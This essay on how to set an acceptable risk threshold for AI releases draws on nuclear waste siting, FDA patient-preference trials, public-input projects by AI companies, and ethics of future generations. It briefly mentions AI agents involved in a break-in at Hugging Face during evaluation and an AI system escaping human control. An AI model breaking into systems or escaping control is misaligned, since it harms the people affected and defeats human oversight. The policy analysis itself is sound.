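Switzerland's federal government, by contrast, removed the cantonal veto from the law after voters in Nidwalden rejected a proposed nuclear waste site in their canton in 1995 and 2002, according to Swissinfo's *Will nuclear waste ever be as welcome in Switzerland*. The waste organisation has since chosen a different site, Nördlich Lägern, near the German border. Citizens are expected to vote on it eventually in a nationwide ballot. A member of a local observers' group told Swissinfo he was sure that most voters would be happy the site was not in their own backyard.

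Local people have reason to see the matter differently. In gfs.bern's Swiss survey, *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 53% of residents around Nördlich Lägern thought lower property values were likely, and 50% expected difficulty selling their farm products. A national vote may be fair to taxpayers, but it lets people with little exposure set the cost ratio for those with a lot.

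A local vote and a payment might work better together. In *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard*, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022) tested combining a local referendum with economic incentives in a randomised choice experiment, and concluded that this could overcome local opposition. A later version of the paper reports that people were less willing to accept nuclear power if the waste would be stored near them. Bonev and colleagues attribute local opposition partly to free-riding, in which people want the electricity but leave the waste to somebody else. Their respondents were making choices in an experiment, though, and didn't have to live with the results.

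### The Facility Siting Credo

In 1990 a workshop of American siting specialists turned lessons from such disputes into a list of guidelines, the Facility Siting Credo. Some concern the process:

- involve everyone affected, seek consensus and work to build trust
- look for volunteers, and consider letting sites compete
- set realistic timetables and keep several options open

Others concern the result:

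- get agreement that leaving things as they are is unacceptable
- choose the solution that best fits the problem
- guarantee strict safety standards and deal with every harmful effect of the facility
- leave the host community better off
- make *contingent agreements*, which settle in advance what will happen if something goes wrong
- spread facilities fairly between regions

Howard Kunreuther, Kevin Fitzgerald and Thomas Aarts tested the list in 1993. They collected questionnaires from people involved in 29 successful and unsuccessful attempts to site waste facilities in the United States and Canada, and compared the answers with an independent judgement of each outcome. Attempts were more likely to succeed where the developer and the community trusted each other, and where residents thought the facility's design was appropriate and met the community's needs. Public participation also helped,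 particularly when it led residents to see the design that way.

The test is weak evidence about causes. The answers describe how people saw the process, and residents who ended up with a plant they liked may remember trusting its builder more than they did at the time. With only 29 cases and more than a dozen guidelines, the researchers also couldn't isolate the effect of each guideline. But their result agrees with the Nevada survey, in which trust mattered and payment had no significant effect.

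### What AI developers could copy

AI researchers, including Koessler and colleagues, have mostly looked to the nuclear industry for numerical limits. The siting of hazardous facilities offers arrangements through which people exposed to the risk can influence a decision before it is final.

The first is a real power to refuse. Massachusetts towns could negotiate but not refuse, and the negotiations led to no plant. Giving every exposed person a veto would be unworkable for AI, but a legislature could let organisations such as hospital associations and software foundations delay a release for a fixed time.

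Delaying a safe model costs much less than forbidding it. In the earlier example, a dangerous model would kill 1,000 hospital patients, or only one if the hospitals had time to repair their systems, and withholding a safe model would lose $300 million. If the model would be useful for two years, a three-month delay would lose an eighth of that benefit, or $37.5 million. If each life is valued at $8 million, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above about 0.5%, while withholding the model altogether is worthwhile only above 3.6%. The hospitals could therefore justify a delay in many cases where a permanent veto would do more harm than good.

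Developers could also involve people earlier. Östhammar had almost two decades of site studies and discussion before its council's final vote, whereas Congress told Nevada that it was the only candidate. An AI company could involve people before it announces a release date, while it can still easily change its plans. For dangerous tests, it would need to do so before the tests begin, since the break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still evaluating the agents.

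People who are consulted early still need to judge what the developer tells them. Swedish municipalities could pay reviewers who didn't depend on SKB, but volunteer software maintainers have no budget for this. A levy on developers could pay for evaluators whom the maintainers choose, and the law could give those evaluators access to the model. Massachusetts also provided money for advice, so that money is not enough without the other arrangements.

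Canada's practice of agreeing in stages would suit AI well. Wabigoon Lake agreed to studies and left its decision on the store itself for later. A developer could likewise seek separate agreement for internal testing, access for a few hundred vetted users, and general release, so that the exposed groups could apply what they learned at each stage to the next. The Credo's contingent agreements would also fit. Before a limited release, a company might promise to suspend access if criminals used the model against a hospital, so that nobody would have to negotiate during the attack.

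### Where the comparison breaks down

A waste store needs only one host, whereas an AI release exposes everyone at once. If a government approaches 20 towns and each independently has a 10% chance of volunteering, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. If a developer must get the agreement of 20 groups exposed to a model, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 20 agree is only 12%. Siting programmes can respect refusals because they can move on to the next town, but an AI company has no other population to try.

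When several towns volunteer to host a facility, those that accept are usually the ones that think the danger is smallest or value the benefits most, so competition between sites also reveals how towns weigh the danger against the benefits. AI developers can't get this information in the same way, because the people exposed to a model don't select themselves, and its release reaches the most worried along with the least worried.

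Even for waste sites, people dispute who counts as affected. In 1982, 79% of voters in the Alberta town of Swan Hills backed a hazardous waste plant, which was then built there. In 1996 the plant leaked toxic chemicals, and health officials warned people to limit how much wild game they ate from the surrounding area, where some residents had never voted on the plant. In Canada's current siting programme, Eagle Lake First Nation has gone to court because it was not counted as a host of the Ignace site. Before an AI release, nobody can draw even a disputed boundary around the people affected, because the victims will depend on whom attackers choose.

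Engineers can design a waste store so that a later generation can remove the waste, but a developer that publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't get them back once thousands of people have copied them. A company that keeps the weights and sells access can still stop, so staged agreement works for that kind of release but ends once weights are published.

Refusal also has different consequences for nuclear waste and AI models. Spent fuel stays dangerous whether or not anyone accepts a store, so every town's refusal leaves it in temporary storage somewhere else. The Credo's advice to get agreement that the present situation is unacceptable therefore has a solid basis for waste. An unreleased model doesn't need a site, so its developer must argue from the benefits people will miss, and those who expect few benefits have less reason to feel obliged to accept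 its release.

Time is the most practical difference. Canada took fourteen years to choose a site and Sweden about thirty to get from its first local studies to government approval, but AI companies replace their models within months. Exposed groups couldn't negotiate each release that slowly, but they could agree standing terms for a whole class of models, such as three months' early access for hospitals and maintainers whenever a model passes a set level of hacking ability. They could reopen those terms every year or after a serious incident.

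## Turning people's judgments into numbers

A town council can accept or refuse a waste store without saying how it weighed the danger, but whoever sets a cost ratio for AI releases needs a number, and few people have one in mind. Opinion polls don't separate how bad people think a danger is from how likely they think it is, but medical researchers have methods that do.

### Three ways to ask

The simplest method is to state the probability in the question. An interviewer describes a model, its benefits and the harm it might do, then asks whether the respondent would release it at a 10% chance of danger. If she says no, the interviewer tries 5%, then 2%, and so on. Someone who would release the model below 2% and withhold it above has a decision threshold of 2%, which implies a cost ratio of 49. She doesn't have to think about ratios, and her own guess about how dangerous AI is doesn't affect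 the result if she accepts the stated figures.

The interviewer can check her answer by asking how many safe models she would let developers withhold to stop one dangerous release. The consistent answer is 49. If she says 10, the interviewer can point out the conflict and ask which answer she wants to change.

A *discrete choice experiment* is less direct. Respondents choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate how much each feature matters. Suppose people choose between release policies that differ in delay and in the chance of a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people. Their choices show that they dislike one extra percentage point of risk as much as five months' delay. If that rate holds at every level of risk, a certain attack is as bad to them as 500 months' delay. If a false alarm would mean a year's delay, their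 cost ratio is about 42 and their threshold is 2.3%, so they would withhold an AI model with a 3% chance of leading to such an attack.

A *deliberative panel*, such as a citizens' assembly, gives people more time and information. Its members could answer the same trade-off questions after hearing from experts. The experts would supply the probability of danger, and the panel would supply the ratio. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on what treatments the health service should offer, had such a panel, its Citizens Council, discuss how much weight to give the severity of an illness.

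### What obese patients would risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sponsored the best-known use of a discrete choice experiment by a regulator. In *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making*, Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) surveyed 540 American adults with obesity, usually defined as a body mass index of at least 30. Respondents chose between imaginary weight-loss devices that differed in effectiveness, safety and other features.

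The researchers used the answers to build a tool that estimates the smallest weight loss a patient would accept for a given risk, and the largest risk she would accept for a given weight loss. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01% chance of death from a device if it helped her lose about 10% of her body weight and keep it off for five years.

In January 2015 the FDA approved an implanted device that blocks nerve signals between the stomach and the brain, although its trial had missed its main weight-loss target. The agency had considered the patient survey, but *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*, from RTI, the research institute that helped run the survey, says nobody can tell how much the answers influenced the approval.

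The phrase "risk-tolerant patient" also obscures a choice about whose preferences to follow. Patients disagreed, and Ho and colleagues wrote that their method allows the FDA to approve effective devices for the patients most willing to take risks. *A Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Regarding Benefits and Risks* (Ho et al., 2016) similarly suggests using such surveys to find groups who would prefer different decisions. Approving a device for the least cautious patients is reasonable because the others can decline it. But if an AI regulator followed the least cautious group, everyone else would be exposed to the model too.

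Regulators have used the method sparingly. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* counted five US device decisions completed by 2020 that included evidence of patients' preferences, and attributed the low number partly to uncertainty about how to design preference studies. More recently, Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss*, designed a discrete choice study to inform the FDA about ways of attaching artificial legs.

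### How deadly diseases change the acceptable error

Drug regulators usually require trials with at most a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what the limit would be if regulators wanted to minimise the total harm from approving drugs that don't work and rejecting drugs that do. For pancreatic cancer, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%.

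An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) shows how the calculation works. They assumed that a drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, and that the two are equally likely before the trial. They then put a cost on each mistake, using national data on death and disability:

- Wrongly rejecting a drug costs each patient the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71.
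- Wrongly approving a drug costs each patient the average harm from medical treatment, which they put at 0.07 for every disease.

They also counted harm to patients during the trial, then looked for the trial size and standard of evidence that minimised expected harm. In this report's terms, approving a useless drug with side effects is a missed danger, and rejecting a good drug is a false alarm. The last column gives the chance of approving a useless drug with that trial size and standard of evidence.

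| Disease | Severity | Cost ratio | Best limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.1 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 16.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 0.6 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.2% |

By this calculation, denying a good drug to someone with pancreatic cancer is about ten times as bad as giving her a useless one. Run backwards, the formula implies that a trial with the usual 2.5% limit on the chance of approving a useless drug, and a 90% chance of detecting a good one, makes sense if a wrong approval is about three times as bad as a wrong rejection.

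Nobody asked these patients what they wanted, however, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions. If pancreatic cancer drugs had a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best limit would rise to 51.2%, so regulators would approve about half of the useless ones. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggested that a board of patient representatives could estimate the harm from each kind of error. The board would only advise, and the FDA would make the final decision, so that no single party could manipulate the result.

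Later researchers did ask patients. In *Patient-centered clinical trials* (2018), Chaudhuri, Ho and colleagues applied the calculation to weight-loss devices and found that limits reflecting patients' preferences could differ substantially from the standard ones. In *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (2023), Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues used patients' choices between imaginary devices to work out the loss from a device that added complications without extending life and the loss from missing a device that worked. In a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best limit was 3.2%, slightly looser than usual.

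Kidney patients wanted much stricter limits. Ben Chaouch, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Bayesian decision analysis in the design of patient-centered clinical trials*, surveyed 599 people on dialysis about an imaginary new device. On average, their answers implied a limit of 1.2% for the risk of bleeding and below 0.1% for serious infection. So asking the people at risk doesn't always lead to faster approval, even when they are seriously ill.

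The results also depend on which patients are asked. Chaudhuri, Ben Chaouch and colleagues (2023) found in *Use of Bayesian decision analysis to maximize value* that people with Parkinson's disease who had already received electrical brain stimulation would accept more risk for a better treatment. Regular users of AI might likewise accept more risk from a new model than people who have never used AI, but researchers would have to ask them to find out.

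### Why medicine is the easier case

Both kinds of error can harm patients. A woman with heart failure may suffer if regulators approve a bad device and may die if they reject a good one, so she can weigh the two mistakes by thinking about her own life. A software maintainer who doesn't use AI has no benefit to weigh against the risk if she answers for herself, and if she answers for the country, she has to judge how much other people's benefits matter.

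A survey about AI could ask respondents how much a false alarm and a missed danger would each harm them personally, and then which policy they think is fair for everyone. The first answers would show who needs protection or compensation, and the second would give officials a ratio of the two harms to use in the public decision. If the two sets of answers differed widely, officials would know that people were willing to accept a burden for others or impose one on them.

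The medical calculation also doesn't show that regulators should relax whenever lives are at stake. A false alarm is worse when the model would help to cure a deadly disease, which favours releasing it, but a missed danger is worse when the model could be misused to kill people, which favours withholding it.

### Combining the answers

Suppose three equally large groups give cost ratios of 10, 20 and 400 for the model with a 3% chance of danger. The third group might be the hospital patients. A regulator could combine the answers in several ways.

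| Rule | Combined ratio | Decision threshold | Choice at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the ratios | 20 | 4.8% | release |
| Mean of the ratios | 143 | 0.7% | withhold |
| Mean of the thresholds | 20.3 | 4.7% | release |
| Most cautious group | 400 | 0.25% | withhold |

The regulator has the same answers in every row, so choosing a rule is a value judgment. The median gives each group one vote, however strongly it feels. If the patients' ratio were 4 million instead of 400, the median would still be 20. The mean takes account of strong feelings, but it also lets a group gain influence by exaggerating. If the patients claimed a ratio of 4,000, they would raise the mean to 1,343. The least cautious group has much less influence, because even if it lowered its ratio from 10 to 0, the mean would fall only to 140.

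Averaging the thresholds seems as natural as averaging the ratios, but it leads to the opposite decision. A high ratio corresponds to a threshold near zero, and a threshold can't go below zero, so the third group can't lower this average much.

A ratio also leaves out the size of each loss, which the regulator needs to know. Suppose a false alarm would cost a member of either of the first two groups $100, while a missed danger would cost a member of the first group $1,000 and a member of the second $2,000. A patient with a ratio of 400 might lose $100 from a false alarm and $40,000 from a missed danger, or only $1 and $400. In the first case, the three people's total losses give a ratio of about 143, and the regulator should withhold the model. In the second, the ratio is about 17, and the regulator should release it. A survey should therefore ask how bad each error would be, using the same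 units for everyone, not only how many times worse one is than the other.

Totals like these are open to the same objection as cost-benefit analysis, so someone who holds the consent account would instead ask what protection or compensation would lower the most cautious group's ratio.

### What AI companies have asked the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the first well-known experiment in 2023. They recruited 1,002 American adults to help write a *constitution*, a list of principles that a company uses to train a model (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They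 submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and statements they judged irrelevant or hateful.

The researchers wanted to avoid a "tyranny of the majority", so they used software to sort participants into two opinion groups and scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it. A statement had to score about 0.72 to enter the constitution, which required support from at least about 72% of each group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. That is partly fair, since a small minority scattered across both groups couldn't block a statement, but a simple majority wasn't enough to pass one.

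About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. Huang and colleagues trained one research model on each constitution. The model trained on the public one showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested, and the two did equally well in language and maths. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to its own constitution.

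Participants never had to weigh a false alarm against a missed danger, because they voted on each principle separately. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address how to trade off conflicting principles and left this to the model. Their scoring rule would also work badly for setting the cost ratio. Suppose 90% of one group and 10% of another want to release the 3% model, and everyone else wants to withhold it. "Release it" and "withhold it" would both score 0.09, and the researchers would discard both, leaving the company to decide the question that divided the public.

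In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways of gathering public input. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger exercise that August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed parts of the Model Spec, postponed some proposals and rejected others. The 80% figure may overstate how far people agreed with the Model Spec itself, since OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human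 preferences.

A person who ranks a refusal above a full answer may be weighing the two errors for that prompt. But nobody told participants how likely a user was to misuse an answer, so their rankings don't show how many times worse one error is than the other. OpenAI says that participants judged behaviours in isolation, without weighing trade-offs between principles, and that it is less likely to adopt changes to the highest-level rules, which cover the most serious dangers. In a later post, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in such work.

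Other organisers have given people more time to deliberate. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots and question experts. In 2025 Stanford used the same format with several companies to discuss AI agents. These forums were about how AI products should treat their users, not when a company should withhold a model.

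Surveys about AI catastrophes have mostly asked how likely people think one is, not what probability they would accept. A survey that asked for an acceptable probability would also have to state the period it covers. If people would accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from each model release, and developers release 20 models a year, the total chance is about 2% a year, which the same people might refuse.

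### How the numbers can mislead

People give different answers to the same problem when the wording changes. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose a response to a disease expected to kill 600. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result, but only 22% of a second group chose it when told that 400 people would die. A survey that describes a model as "97% likely to be safe" might likewise produce a lower cost ratio than one that describes it as "3% likely to be dangerous".

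Researchers can test for this by giving different wordings to randomly chosen halves of the sample. Suppose one wording gives a ratio of 15 and the other gives 60. The break-even ratio for the 3% model is about 32, so the decision to release it would depend on which wording was used. But if the chance of danger were 10%, both ratios would favour withholding the model.

Small probabilities cause more trouble, because people struggle to tell them apart. Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Kahneman found in 2001 that people judged a chemical plant about equally risky whether its yearly chance of killing a neighbour was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million, unless they could compare it with more familiar risks. For AI, if a respondent treats 1% and 0.1% as equally tiny, their answer could imply a cost ratio of 99 or 999. The obesity survey also depended on a very small risk, the 1-in-10,000 chance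 of death.

Better explanations can help. Healthcare Economist (2025), a health economist's blog, lists recommendations for patient surveys, including a tutorial and a quiz for people who complete the survey on their own. An AI survey could also compare the danger with the risks of driving or surgery. But the comparison can influence the answer, because the same risk looks smaller beside heart disease than beside a plane crash.

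Whoever pays for a survey usually has the most influence over its questions. Six medical device companies and the FDA funded the heart failure study, and company researchers helped develop the survey. The calculated limit of 3.2% would make approval slightly easier, which suits the companies. The result may still be right, and the researchers published a spreadsheet that lets anyone change the assumptions.

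The AI companies had even more control. OpenAI chose the prompts and acknowledges that its selection shaped the feedback. Anthropic's project removed a proposal that AI should report illegal activity, on the grounds that changing the constitution wouldn't give the model this ability. The researchers also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because an earlier trial without the filter had produced poor data. Some of those people may face dangers from AI without benefiting from it, so a survey about release decisions should include them and spend longer explaining the subject.

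An independent agency could reduce these problems by letting developers and representatives of the people at risk agree on the questionnaire. They should also agree on the rule for combining answers before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, if the answers were 10, 20 and 400, a developer could argue for the median (20) and the hospitals for the mean (about 143). Both methods are defensible, so each side could choose the one that supports the decision it already wanted.

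## People who cannot be asked

Researchers can survey hospital patients and software maintainers, but not people who will be born in 2100. They could also survey a farmer in Kenya, but no American or Chinese regulator has to act on her answer. A missed danger could harm all of these people, so whoever sets the cost ratio must decide how much to count the losses of those who cannot hold the decision-maker to account.

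### Consent on behalf of the unborn

In *Burying Uncertainty*, Shrader-Frechette (1993) asked whether one generation may accept a risk for later ones. The US government planned to bury spent nuclear fuel at Yucca Mountain, keep it retrievable for fifty years, and then stop monitoring it. Regulations required the canisters to last only 300 years, although the waste would stay dangerous for more than 10,000. The leaks would begin long after the people who had used the electricity had died.

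Supporters of burying nuclear waste could say that today's representatives consent for future people, as legislators do whenever they build a dam or borrow money. Shrader-Frechette replies that the two or three generations that benefit from nuclear power are a small minority of those the waste will affect. Living people had not agreed either, since 80% of Nevadans opposed the site. She also uses Rawls's idea that people should put up with unjust majority decisions only if the burdens even out over time, which can't happen when later generations carry most of the risk. Informed consent also requires someone to disclose the danger, which nobody can do for a site's next 10,000 years.

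She shows that nobody has consented to burial, but future people haven't consented to any alternative either. If the government leaves the waste on the surface, they inherit the risk from that too. The better reason for her proposal is that it lets future people change the decision.

She recommends *negotiated, monitored, retrievable storage*, in which the government would build several regional stores, monitor them for about a century, and only then decide whether to bury the waste. Host communities would negotiate the terms but, unlike the Nordic towns, could not refuse a store, because many had benefited from nuclear power. She estimates that six or seven such stores would cost about as much over the century as one permanent repository.

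The Sierra Club, an American conservation group, objected that storage leaves the problem to our descendants. Shrader-Frechette answers that burial is the lighter burden only if it is safe, which is the point in dispute. Kermisch, a philosopher at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, separates close future generations from remote ones, who may no longer know where the waste is and so would benefit little from a right to retrieve it. She concludes that retrievable disposal has fewer benefits than people usually assume.

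### What would make an AI release retrievable

A withheld model resembles stored waste, because its developer can still release it later, whereas nobody can recall published weights. Selling access falls in between, and whether such a release is retrievable depends on three things:

- the developer keeps control of every copy, which means preventing theft as well as not publishing
- somebody monitors how people use the model and would notice the harm
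- users can still manage without it

Being able to withdraw a model after release reduces the harm from a missed danger. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should withhold a model that has a 3% chance of being dangerous. If the developer could withdraw the model in time to prevent 90% of the harm, a missed danger would be only 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and release would be the better choice.

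The third condition is the easiest to lose. After ten years, hospitals might depend on a model so heavily that withdrawing it would kill patients. Shrader-Frechette wanted the law to limit how long each storage site could operate and how much it could hold. A legislature could similarly make permission to sell a powerful model expire after, say, three years, so that later officials would have to decide again while they could still withdraw the model without serious harm.

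None of this helps if the danger is a self-spreading pathogen or an AI system that escapes human control. For these dangers, waiting is the only choice that can be undone.

### The non-identity problem

The British philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies change who is born, because they change when people meet and have children. Suppose a release in 2026 leaves the world of 2150 poorer. The people living then would not have existed without it, so if their lives are worth living, the release hasn't made any of them worse off. This is the *non-identity problem*.

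Shrader-Frechette replies that the victim's identity doesn't matter. A flight attendant who carelessly leaves a cabin door unsecured wrongs the injured passengers, whoever they turn out to be. The example shows that we can wrong people we can't identify, but it doesn't fully answer Parfit, since the passengers would have existed anyway. Parfit still thought we had reasons to care about the future, but he thought they couldn't rest on harm to particular individuals.

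The non-identity problem has less force when the missed danger is extinction. An AI system that killed everyone would kill about eight billion people who already exist, and each of them would have an ordinary complaint. The problem also concerns choices between futures that both contain people, so it doesn't settle how bad it would be if nobody were born at all. Anyone setting the cost ratio still has to answer that question, and the answer can change the ratio a great deal.

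### People who would die waiting

Delaying superintelligence also harms people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. In the threshold formula, each person loses 1,360 years from a false alarm and 40 from a missed danger, so the cost ratio is only about 0.03.

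Most people who want caution would rather wait than give up superintelligence for ever, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait. His formula says to launch once the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is today's yearly death rate (2.5%), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.07%), and *r* is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the launch point is about 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, people should wait about nine years. Starting from 20%, they should wait about eight months, and from 3% not at all. Discounting future years of life at 3% lowers the launch point to about 15%.

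Bostrom doesn't recommend a policy on this basis, and his more detailed models often favour a pause of months or a few years once a system is ready and researchers can test it. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less careful countries or becoming permanent.

He counts everyone alive now, in every country, but their interests differ. The old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and can't wait as long. He warns that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may keep postponing the launch. But the poor gain only if the treatments reach them, and he leaves most questions about how the benefits would be shared out of the paper. The highest acceptable risk also depends on the 1,400 years. In the simple model, it would fall from 97% to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years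 to the average life.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls this kind of case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be keener on an early launch than most people. His objection shows that people don't judge such gambles only by their own life expectancy.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones considers income instead of longer life. In the simplest version of the model in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society can switch AI off at any time and keep what it has gained. Jones asks how long society should keep using it.

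Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10% of a year's consumption and a 1% chance of losing six times a year's consumption, which is an expected loss of 6%. Continuing is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the expected loss equals the gain.

When that happens depends on how fast extra income loses its value. Economists measure this with a *risk aversion coefficient*. At a coefficient of 1, known as log utility, doubling your income is worth the same whether you are rich or poor. At higher values, each doubling is worth less than the last, so people soon have more to lose by dying than to gain by getting richer. Solving the model for three values gives:

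| Risk aversion coefficient | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | about 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

Jones found the first row surprising, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. At a coefficient of 2, even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most about 14%, because extra consumption can add only a limited amount of value to a life. In a version with a single gamble, Jones (2025) finds a maximum risk of 33% with log utility and around 2% at higher coefficients.

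Studies of how people treat money can narrow down the coefficient, but they observe people risking their own income. They provide little evidence about how much risk of extinction a person may impose on others for the sake of growth. Bostrom also notes that in Jones's work the acceptable risk rises greatly if AI lengthens lives. A planner would then be trading lives for lives, and the declining value of extra income would matter less.

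### Whose lives go into the sum

Neither Bostrom's paper nor Jones's simple model counts the people whom extinction would prevent from being born. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves that analysis for later. In 2003 he showed that, if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

A variation on Bostrom's figures shows how much this matters. It assumes that a ten-year delay would make superintelligence completely safe. About 22% of people now alive would die during the delay, so each living person would lose an average of 301 years of expected life. If a dangerous system were launched now, each would lose 1,099 years, the life they could have expected after the delay. The calculation then adds the lives of future people, at 80 years each.

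| Who counts | Cost ratio | Decision threshold | Choice at a 3% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 3.7 | 21% | launch |
| Also 100 billion future people | 7 | 13% | launch |
| Also 1 trillion future people | 37 | 2.6% | wait |
| Also 10 trillion future people | 336 | 0.3% | wait |

At today's birth rate, a trillion births would take about 7,500 years. The people in the table agree about the technology, the danger and the value of a year of life, and differ only on whose years to include.

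People who consider only themselves can be even more reckless. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. A 70-year-old founder might reasonably want to launch when a parent of young children would not.

Discounting can also remove future people from a calculation. At 3% a year, an analyst treats $19 billion of damage in a hundred years as $1 billion today. That is sensible if somebody invests the $1 billion now and pays the victims later. Shrader-Frechette proposed a fund of this kind for nuclear waste, a *public-legacy trust* paid for by those who had benefited from the electricity. Without such a fund, discounting only makes the victims' losses look smaller, and no fund can compensate people who were never born because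 humanity died out.

### Institutions that speak for future people

In private law, when someone asks a court to change a trust whose beneficiaries include unborn people, the court appoints a guardian to represent them. Shrader-Frechette reports that about fifty US federal statutes mentioned future generations in 1993, but that none let anyone sue on their behalf. She wanted a "public defender for the future", with technical staff and the power to challenge laws and regulations.

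A few countries have tried something similar.

| Country | Powers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, from 2001 | A parliamentary commissioner could demand information and hold up bills while preparing an opinion | Parliament did not replace the commissioner when his term ended in 2006 |
| Hungary, from 2008 | An ombudsman could investigate complaints and intervene in court cases | A reorganisation in 2012 turned the post into a deputy's job in a general ombudsman's office |
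| Wales, from 2016 | A commissioner can review public bodies and make recommendations, which they must follow or give reasons for rejecting | The office still exists |

The best-known test of Wales's future generations law was a planned motorway near Newport. The Future Generations Commissioner opposed it, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, although a planning inspector had recommended building it. The First Minister said the cost alone was a reason to stop, so it's hard to tell how much the commissioner's opposition contributed. When campaigners tried to use the same law against a school closure that year, a judge rejected their attempt and described the law as general and aspirational.

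The offices in Israel and Hungary had more power to obstruct, and politicians abolished or weakened them. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a commissioner able to delay AI releases would need protection from the governments and companies that opposed her.

Some theorists would reserve seats in parliament for future people. In 1996 Andrew Dobson proposed that environmental groups elect the proxies who fill them. New Zealand has had reserved Māori seats since 1867, but Māori voters can remove a representative who serves them badly. Unborn people can't, so their proxies would answer to whoever chose them. Proxies chosen by safety campaigners might set a high cost for missed dangers relative to false alarms, and proxies chosen by developers might set a low one. Both could claim to represent future people, who might be harmed either by a catastrophe or by a delay in developing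 cures.

In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030, and parliament responded by moving its target for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The judges relied on the freedoms of young people already alive, so they didn't have to settle whether the unborn have rights. The court accepted that Germany might also owe some protection to the complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal, but found no violation.

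### People in other countries

In 2024 a United Nations advisory body examined seven international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none of them.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies open to every member. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026 the assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour of the panel's members, and the United States, where most leading developers are based, voted against.

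About 60 countries signed a statement of principles at a summit in Paris in February 2025, but the US and Britain declined. At a New Delhi summit a year later, more than 80 countries, including the US and China, endorsed another. Neither statement binds developers or sets an acceptable level of danger. A government can sign both and still consider only its own citizens when it decides how to treat a release.

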